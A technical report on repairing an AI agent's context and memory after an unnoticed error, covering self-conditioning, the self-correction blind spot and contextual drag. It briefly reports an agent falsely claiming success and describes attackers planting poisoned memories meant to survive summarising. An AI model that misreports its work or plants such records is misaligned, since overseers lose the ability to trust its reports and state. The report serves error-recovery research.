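# Restoring an AI agent's context and memory after an undetected error

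## Where an agent stores information and how one error spreads through it

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model only takes in and produces text, so to act, it writes a request, such as to run a command, edit a file or query a database. The software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which then chooses its next action. One task can take hundreds of these steps.

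Over many steps, an agent will sometimes accept something false and keep working from it. A person may find the mistake later and repair the damaged files or database. By then the agent has usually copied the false statement to several other places, including the conversation the model rereads at every step, its working plan, and perhaps a record it will load in a later session. Restoring the agent means correcting or removing those copies too, along with any conclusions the agent drew from them.

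### The loop and its notation

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. When the user replies, the software sends the whole history again, because each request to the model is stateless. At each step, the model has only its general knowledge from training and the text the software sends it.

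That software is the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it by four things it must supply while the task runs: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. According to *HarnessBridge* (2026), the model sees a version of events that the harness has constructed and affects the environment only through actions that the harness dispatches.

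Everything the model reads at one step is its context. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, break a single step $t$ into three parts. The model $\pi$ draws a decision $u_t$ from the context $c_t$ ("draws" because the same context can yield different decisions on different tries):

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t)$$

The decision acts on the environment, which moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. With $T$ for the way the environment responds, that is

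$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, u_t)$$

The harness then applies its updating rule $U$, which adds both the decision and the observation to the context:

$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that the state $s_t$ may contain facts the model cannot observe, while the context contains only the history it can see.

An error in $c_t$ can spread in two ways. It can pass directly into $c_{t+1}$, since the harness normally keeps the old context and adds to it. It can also enter the environment through the decision $u_t$, and later observations will then return it to the context, where it looks like independent evidence. Zhuang and colleagues note that in the standard loop, an agent that recognises its error late can only append corrective actions to this history.

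Let $m_t$ be the agent's long-term memory at step $t$, meaning the store of records it keeps outside its context. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the harness builds each context from the task's history, persistent memory and installed skills, and an action may change that memory as well as the environment. A decision can therefore turn $m_t$ into $m_{t+1}$, and a later context can contain something read from $m_{t+1}$. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes the whole store from the portion retrieved at one step, and uses $m_t$ only for that portion. The distinction matters for repair because a false record can stay in the store for any number of steps before a matching query brings it into a context.

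### Where information persists

An agent stores information first in its context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to that company's programming agent, lists the context's contents as the conversation history, file contents, command outputs, project instructions, saved memory, loaded skills and system instructions. Much of this only grows. Bolin explains that in Codex each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so that the provider can reuse its earlier computation. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one unchanged. Editing an early turn would lose that saving, so it is cheaper to leave a mistake in place. IBM's *Context poisoning* explains that in the company's own agent, Bob, a wrong statement in the transcript goes back to the model with every prompt, and the model treats it as fact.

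The scratchpad is the agent's working notes and plans. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a task plan. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends to-do lists and notes files, which the agent can reread after its context has been cleared. A false line in the notes also remains after the conversation that produced it has been cleared.

Compaction creates a third copy. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool outputs, then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. If the agent based its design on an early misreading, the summary is likely to keep the misreading and drop the raw output that would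 expose it. Codex has moved to a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item instead of readable text, so a person looking for the false statement cannot simply search the summary.

Long-term memory persists after a task ends. Claude Code lets the agent save notes for itself and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. Anthropic tells users that the model treats these notes as context rather than as enforced settings. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, sorts the contents of such stores into episodes (raw traces of what happened), facts, user preferences, skills (procedures the agent can run again) and ledgers of unfinished tasks. An agent condenses episodes into facts and turns successful runs into skills, so a fault in an early record can reappear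 in a later one that has no reference to the first. A derived record is a summary, conclusion, cached result or procedure made from an earlier record in this way. Ding and colleagues consider a corrupted skill far more dangerous than a corrupted fact, because the model may weigh a fact against other evidence, whereas a skill runs when called.

The last place is external state, which includes files, databases, payments and sent messages. Harnesses can restore some of it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but its snapshots do not cover remote databases, outside services or deployments. AgentRewind restores the agent's working folder but cannot undo network requests.

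### Errors that nobody notices

In this report, an undetected error is a false statement or wrong action that enters the agent's state at some step without the model, the harness or any person flagging it, so the agent takes it as given in later steps. If the error enters at step $k$ and someone discovers it at step $d$, the detection delay is $d-k$ steps. The agent made every decision in between from a state that contained the error, but not all of those decisions depended on it. Identifying the ones that did is a large part of the repair.

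A crash is easier to recover from than an undetected error. When a program stops, a connection times out or a command returns an error code, the harness can detect the failure immediately and retry or go back to the last saved state, with some confidence that this state is sound. By the time someone discovers an undetected error, every state saved since it occurred is bad, and nobody may know when it occurred.

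Ordinary code can catch silent failures in which an agent misreports what it did, by comparing the report with the real state. This would expose Macedo's motivating case, an agent that hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. The comparison doesn't catch the error when the agent did exactly what it reported but acted on a false premise.

An attacker can also plant false information, and may word it to survive summarising or try again after it is found. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that an attacker writes during one ordinary interaction and that take effect long after the session has ended. They observe that filtering the current prompt cannot help because the harm is already in stored state. Once someone has found the planted record, though, the repair is the same as for an honest mistake, which means finding the copies and the things built on them and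 dealing with each. Work on attacks is therefore usable evidence here. The vocabulary also overlaps, since IBM's "context poisoning" involves no attacker.

### An invented example: the shop's orders

In this invented example, an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old system to a new billing system. At step 8 it looks at a column named "amount", which holds whole numbers such as 1999, and concludes that the amounts are in euros. They are in cents, so the agent reads a €19.99 order as €1,999.

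At step 9 the agent writes "amounts are in euros" into its plan, but the amounts are already in cents. At steps 10 to 14 it correctly completes an unrelated task, matching customer accounts in the old system to accounts in the new one and saving the matches in a file. The new system expects cents, so at step 15 the agent writes a script that multiplies every amount by 100. By step 30 it has converted and loaded 40,000 rows with amounts a hundred times too large. No tool returns an error, and the row counts match. At step 33 the agent saves a long-term memory, "the old shop system stores amounts in euros", and stores the script as a reusable skill. At step 41 it emails the shop's accountant an estimate of €240,000 in unpaid orders, when the true figure is €2,400.

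At step 50, after a detection delay of 42 steps, a person notices the inflated amounts and restores the billing database from a backup made before the first row was added. The database is now correct, and the state of the agent's other stores is described below.

| Place | What it holds after the database is restored |
|---|---|
| Context | The conclusion from step 8, later reasoning that assumes it, and tool results reporting 40,000 rows loaded |
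| Scratchpad | The line "amounts are in euros" in the plan |
| Compaction summary | None yet; the next one will probably carry the conclusion over as an established fact |
| Long-term memory: fact | "The old shop system stores amounts in euros", ready for any later session |
| Long-term memory: skill | A script that multiplies by 100 |
| External state | An email with a false figure, in someone else's inbox |

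A search for the word "euros" would find the plan and the memory, but it could easily miss the script, where a factor of 100 is enough to cause the damage without any mention of euros. If the person tells the agent to carry on, the obvious next step is to load the orders again with the existing script. The transcript also describes a database that no longer exists, which causes separate problems. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk, but the note does not correct the agent's earlier conclusions.

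### A documented case: false goals in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar case in a real agent. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game after 813 hours, and a second run with a finalized harness took 406.5 hours.

The harness had most of the stores described above. It replaced the recent history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the accumulated summaries every 1,000. The model kept a primary, secondary and tertiary goal, along with several lesser ones. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations.

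At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player must instead bring him an item called Tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Several times the agent concluded that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it. The Google team describes a worse form of the problem, in which misinformation about the state of the game gets into many parts of the context at once, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. The agent then pursued impossible goals and repeated the same incorrect statements. The critic did not reliably prevent such fixations, and the team lists it among their causes.

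The case shows that false goals can persist through repeated summarising, but not how often they do, because Google gives no count of these episodes and a livestream is not a controlled experiment. Unlike the error in the billing example, the Tea came from knowledge of the other games that the model had acquired in training, so wiping the context would have removed the false goal but not its source. For the second run, Zhang's harness included an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge. This seems to have helped in part, though the Google team suspects that it also kept the model from using some useful knowledge.

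### What restoration must achieve

Restoration has to remove the error's influence, so that from now on the agent decides roughly as it would have if it had read the column correctly at step 8. It also has to keep the sound work, which in the shop's case is the matched customer accounts. Finally, it has to keep the agent's knowledge of what happened outside its memory, because the accountant has the email whether or not the agent remembers sending it.

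Few tools exist for this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 200 with writing it and only 27 with any form of rollback. They argue that rollback matters once an agent keeps records that have consequences, and a saved script that multiplies invoices by 100 is plainly such a record. For state that really is short-lived, they accept the objection that neglecting rollback is sensible triage, since most of what agents store is disposable and a wrong preference can simply be overwritten.

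The three aims also conflict. Deleting everything the agent has written since step 8 would remove the error, but also the customer matches and all knowledge of the email. Keeping everything would leave the error in place. Even a careful repair can't remove every trace of the false belief, because the agent has to know that it gave the accountant a figure of €240,000 in order to send a correction. The figure must therefore stay in its context, marked as sent and wrong.

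## How a model's own unnoticed errors affect its next steps

Experiments suggest that language models make more mistakes when their context already contains a mistake of their own, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. This can make even work that didn't rely on the earlier mistake somewhat suspect. In the shop example, the agent misread a column at step 8 and then matched customer accounts at steps 10 to 14. A person repairing the damage would probably keep the matching because it had nothing to do with currency, but it may still contain errors because the agent did it with the misreading in its context.

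### Self-conditioning and what resembles it

Long runs also fail because small risks add up. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to define a horizon $H_s$, the length at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

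$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing a run without an error falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps, so improving accuracy by less than one percentage point allows a run ten times longer with the same chance of an error.

The formula holds only while $p$ stays constant. If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by a tenth of a percentage point with every step, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at step 29. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a rise of this sort. It sets the error rate at depth $d$, given that every earlier step was correct, to

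$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate, $\gamma$ is the speed at which the model's attention to earlier text decays, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which it can still make use of what it wrote. There are no past mistakes in this model, so self-conditioning plays no part. The rate rises because there is more text.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked for such a rise in Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. The model had to keep a ledger for 400 steps and flag records it had already seen. In runs with no earlier error, it made 3 flagging mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. These counts are small, and the later steps were also harder because the longest gaps between repeated records occur only late in a run.

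An error can also persist without causing new ones. In another test, Serval added ten to the ledger's running counter once, in the line the model had just written. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the counter was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs, because the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. Most of the shop's damage is of this kind, since the script correctly multiplied 40,000 amounts based on a false premise.

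| Process | What the chance of a new mistake depends on | What correcting the earlier answers does to later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Nothing earlier in the run | Nothing |
| Length degradation | How much text has accumulated | Nothing |
| Carried error | Unchanged; later steps follow properly from a wrong value | Makes their results right |
| Self-conditioning | How many mistakes the text contains | Makes new mistakes rarer |

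Self-conditioning cannot shorten $H_s$, because it starts only after the first mistake, where the horizon ends. It matters during the detection delay, which was 42 steps in the shop's case. At a steady error rate of 1% per step, the agent has a 34% chance of making at least one more mistake in that time. If the first mistake raised the rate to 5% (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance would be 88%.

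### The running-sum experiment

Whole-task success falls whether a model's error rate is constant or rising, as Serval points out, so the fall alone cannot distinguish between the two. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately. To avoid counting errors carried over from earlier turns, they marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous answer properly, even when that answer was wrong.

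The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50%, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on. The difficulty came from having to carry the total along, since the models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly when tested on each alone.

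To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is entirely correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. Any further drop as the fraction of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes, because the length is unchanged. The team found both effects. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer. The largest tested, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still lost accuracy steadily as the fraction of wrong answers grew.

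Models that reason at length before answering were the exception. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The harness also deletes the reasoning from past turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not have the same effect.

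This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it may not carry over to agents. The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier totals in their reasoning. They didn't need to, because every word they had received was still in the conversation, with the dictionary at the top. The shop's agent is wrong about a column, and fresh thinking helps only if it rereads the column. After compaction, the rows it originally read may no longer be in its context.

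To protect ordinary models, the team also tried showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. This improved accuracy, and shorter windows helped more. Keeping a running total suits this remedy unusually well because the model needs only the last total and the next word, whereas real tasks often depend on something said much earlier. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, removing the model's own turns reduced the drift it had created, but in another test mode those turns helped it remember inconspicuous constraints. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with splitting the work into isolated steps, and found that isolation improved the reliability of long runs most.

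Prompting models at every turn to verify their last total, and to recompute the whole sum if necessary, worked less well. Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

To find evidence outside the artificial task, Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotations of failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run collapsed. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions that call for tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). Nobody altered the histories in these runs, so the figures don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, since an agent may also repeat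 a bad search because it can't find a better one.

### The self-correction blind spot

Self-conditioning concerns new mistakes. Whether a model corrects the original mistake without prompting is a separate, older question. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described hallucination snowballing, in which a model generates a false statement and then tends to generate text that agrees with it. This might happen because the model lacks the correct information, or because it has it but fails to use it.

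Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own unfinished reply to "what is 1 + 1" already contains the answer 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as

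$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning mode. This figure is the relative drop in correct answers when the error is the model's own rather than the user's, not the share of its own errors that a model misses. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to flaws in multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

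The figure depends on planted errors, many of which the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's errors. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of these errors that a model could have caught in its own output. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, in which case attributing the errors to someone else would not help.

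Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. In an agent, though, the harness would have to add the word without knowing which outputs are wrong. The experiment also tests the model partway through the reply that contains the error, whereas an agent's misreading at step 8 is many messages back by step 30. The agent may also have saved the misreading to a file and read it back, in which case the model receives it as a tool result and not as its own words.

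### Which errors models recover from

Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models are worse at repairing their own mistakes. Under Li's error depth hypothesis, stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain come from how the model understood the problem, and rereading the solution does not fix them. Li gave three models 500 school mathematics problems and asked each to recheck the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of its 148.

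The hypothesis fits the shop's agent, which misread the column but made no arithmetic errors. However, Li's data give the hypothesis little support. The data include only 30 errors for DeepSeek, so the confidence intervals overlap. When the models classified their own errors, 63% of Claude's were errors of setup or logic, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's. If the hypothesis were right, Claude should have corrected fewer of its errors than GPT-3.5, but it corrected slightly more.

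*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives evidence to the contrary, from tasks closer to an agent's work. Among financial modelling tasks in which something went wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% and finished 45% correctly. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, fixed at least one error in 47% but finished only 9% correctly, because the rest of its work was already too flawed. These errors include program crashes, which are obvious when they happen, so the comparison does not establish what happens after silent errors.

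Models can also recover from an error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the private reasoning of several models. DeepSeek's R1 models usually carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems. The team compared activations from these runs with those from ordinary runs and extracted a direction that distinguishes the two. Pushing activations along that direction made the models better at spotting errors.

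Recovery was much rarer from natural errors than from planted ones. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the unaltered problems. It still gave the correct answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all the unaltered problems. A natural error is the result of the model's own reasoning, so it doesn't conflict with what the model would otherwise have worked out, as a planted error does. Experiments with planted errors may therefore make recovery look easier than it is.

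How much a reasoning mode helps also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on problems that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

### Competing explanations

Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from how models are trained. Much of that training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers probably continues with another wrong answer. This would explain why larger models also self-condition, since they are better at such prediction.

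In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question, inserted one or more wrong answers as if the models had given them, and asked the same question again. In three small open models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the subject, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models tended to repeat the wrong answers, even though the team had picked them at random from a list of options and the models were unlikely to choose many of them on their own.

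Models may instead treat what they have written as settled. Tsui found some evidence for this in two small models. Subtracting the average difference between the "own error" and "user's error" conditions from their activations made them correct more of their own errors, while a random change of the same size mostly did not. However, the design cannot separate authorship from position, because the user's error was in a finished message and the model's was in an unfinished one. Nam and colleagues' results also fit this view poorly. If models gave special credence to their own words, a wrong answer attributed to the model should lower accuracy clearly more than one suggested by the user. On spatial problems given to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the answer attributed to the model lowered accuracy by 37% on average, and the user's suggestion lowered it by 39%.

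Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. In five common collections of examples for ordinary models, the median answer contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections for reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, which is good evidence because Tsui changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too. This explains why a model leaves an error alone, but not why it would go on to make unrelated ones. Pattern continuation remains the better explanation for those, though it is unproven. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that no theory yet predicts how models degrade over long tasks.

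### Newer models and real agents

Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Two of Li's three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the large models in the running-sum experiment are from 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the altered-history test on the leading models of late 2026. Nam and colleagues come closest, but they asked the same question again, so they showed that a model repeats a wrong answer, not that it does worse on a different next step. Their results do suggest that reasoning before answering only partly protects a model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons first and still lost accuracy. *Contextual Drag* (2026) likewise found that failed attempts in the context make reasoning models more prone to errors, though the effect is weaker in frontier models than in small ones.

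Current models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score fell far less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex harness, which suggests that the decline depends partly on the harness. The benchmark does not separate the effect of self-conditioning from the effects of task length or difficulty. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, a run of 196 tool calls in which each call depended on earlier results.

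Studies of real agent runs mainly show that agents do not correct their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the false belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

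In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested recovery from 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message. The researchers restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models continue. Without any hint that something was wrong, the best model fully recovered in 16% of cases. This standard was strict, since the model had to repair the damage, finish the task and, where there was a user, disclose the error, and at least 15 of the errors could not be fixed. Most models were continuing another model's history, so the result measures how they handle inherited silent errors more than how they handle their own. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, including those in which the model received help. The original error,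 in some cases a duplicate payment, remained in 40 of them.

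## Whether telling the agent about the error is enough

Models rarely recover from a silent error without a hint that something is wrong, so the simplest remedy is to tell the agent. After restoring the billing database at step 50, the shop's owner could add a message to the conversation saying that the amounts are in cents, not euros, and leave the rest of the context unchanged.

This works if four premises hold:

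1. The model reads the correction.
2. It accepts the correction.
3. It identifies every later step that relied on the error.
4. It reasons afresh where those steps fail, instead of adjusting its old answer.

Suppose the agent accepts the correction, fixes the line in its plan, removes the factor of 100 from its script and reloads the orders correctly. The owner then asks for a month-end summary, and the agent reports €240,000 in unpaid orders instead of €2,400 because it copied the total from the email it sent at step 41. Nothing in that email shows that the total depended on the column.

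### Reading and accepting the correction

The first premise is the most likely to hold, because the message is short and sits at the end of the context. It is less likely to hold after compaction, since the summary may keep the old conclusion and omit the correction.

Whether an agent accepts a correction depends partly on how specific the message is. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a general instruction to correct any misinformation in the input. Even with this instruction, the models' accuracy on questions they could otherwise answer stayed between 10% and 72% below its original level. The instruction made the results worse for one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

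A model can also say that it accepts a correction without acting on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified them a turn later. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they revised more often than they acknowledged, so whether an agent acknowledges a correction is weak evidence of whether it has acted on it. The final answers also kept traces of the abandoned interpretation. By the team's measure, code had about twice as many as prose, perhaps because a program builds its assumptions into its structure. One of the two models also served as the judge, and the study tested clarifications of ambiguous requests rather than corrections of false facts.

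### Finding everything that relied on the error

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested the third premise on structured documents, such as invoices and project schedules, that a user and a model had built up in conversation. The user asks for one local change, and the model must also update every field that depends on it and leave the others alone. When they could see both the document and the conversation, six models got everything right in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases. Most of their mistakes were fields they failed to update. Generating three revisions and selecting one improved accuracy by 2.2% to 9.7%.

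These documents had at most about 100 fields, all shown to the model. The shop's agent would have to search 42 steps of conversation, a script, a memory store and an email, so it would probably miss more. *DeltaLogic* (2026) found that even on short logic problems, small models that reasoned well from fixed premises often failed when one premise changed. They either kept a conclusion that no longer followed or dropped one that still did.

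*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) tested corrections on agents partway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each cell. The team took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, restored the exact situation, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then scored up to three cells that still needed a correct value.

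The models got 51% of those cells right when an uninformative note was added to the conversation, and 66% when the note identified the mistaken action and gave the correct value. The cell named in the note accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained. In the 47 runs where that cell was not scored, the note helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Sonnet 5. These results suggest that a correction mainly fixes the value it names, but they don't directly measure whether the models missed the error's consequences, because the other cells may not have depended on the wrong one.

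### Contextual drag

Even an agent that finds every affected step has to redo the work with its old reasoning still in view. *Contextual Drag*, by Yun Cheng and three colleagues at Princeton, tests whether models can solve problems correctly under that condition. The team gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets: four from mathematics competitions, two of general and scientific knowledge, one of code reasoning and one of number puzzles. In the clean runs, the model saw only the problem. In the others, it also saw one or two wrong solutions and was told to check each one step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. Each model attempted each problem 16 times.

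The team puts the typical drop at 10 to 20 percentage points, though some drops were much larger. The table gives accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and includes two further tests described below. The GPT-OSS models are OpenAI's open models, and Nemotron-32B is Nvidia's.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model itself judged the draft wrong |
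|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | not tested | not tested |

The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed on this set, but GPT-5 lost about six points on each of two other competition sets. The team tested the commercial models only on mathematics because of the cost. A second wrong draft often lowered scores further. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.6% to 42.3% with one wrong draft and to 31.6% with two.

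The team used the Game of 24 to see what the models were taking from the drafts. In this game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. An answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 6, the wrong answer (6 + 2) × (4 + 1) is one relabelling away from the right answer, (6 + 2) × (4 − 1).

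Models gave answers closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not. This held even after the team removed a line allowing them to reuse the draft's sound ideas. Similarity to a draft is not a fault in itself, as the example shows, but accuracy also fell, which suggests that the models copied the draft's faulty approach as well as details of its wording.

### When the model knows the draft is wrong

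An appended correction tells the agent that its earlier work was wrong. The Princeton team tested this by labelling the draft incorrect several times in the prompt and warning the model not to copy its answer. On the AIME 2024 problems, the label did not improve GPT-OSS-20B's score, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's. Nemotron-32B regained more than half of what the wrong draft had taken off its score. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models tested did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, perhaps because the label ruled out one of the options. However, no model beat its no-draft score on GPQA, a science test that is also multiple choice.

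The team also looked separately at the runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, Nemotron-32B did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5%. This selection favours the models, since it leaves out every run in which they missed the error. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore good evidence that, for some models, recognising an error is not enough to stop it from affecting the answer.

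Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers still used the materials to explain the fire, but less so when the correction also gave another cause. Agents may also benefit from a replacement for the wrong information. In a further experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a note giving only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points, while a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. The similarity does not show that people and models share a mechanism.

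### Attempts to remove the drag

The wording of the correction may matter. Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and by their measure, no traces of the old interpretation remained. They describe this as a small check, not a general solution.

The Princeton team tried cleaning the draft before the model used it. In one method, the model corrected the draft and then solved the problem with the corrected version in view. In the other, called filtering here, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's correct steps that fit the strategy. On GPQA, one wrong draft had cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 47.0% to 16.9%. Correcting the draft first raised it to 33.3%, and filtering raised it to 43.7%. Filtering was more reliable across tasks, probably because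 the model wrote the strategy before seeing the draft. Both methods use at least twice as much compute, and neither restored full accuracy on every task.

The team also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when it found a mistake in a draft. Half of the 80,000 training examples contained a wrong draft, followed by a verdict of "incorrect" and a new solution that ignored the draft. The other half contained a correct draft, which the model learned to reuse. When given a wrong draft, the trained model scored 40.6% on AIME 2024, up from 17.5% before training but still below the 51.9% the original model reached with no draft. On AIME 2025, accuracy with a wrong draft rose by only two points.

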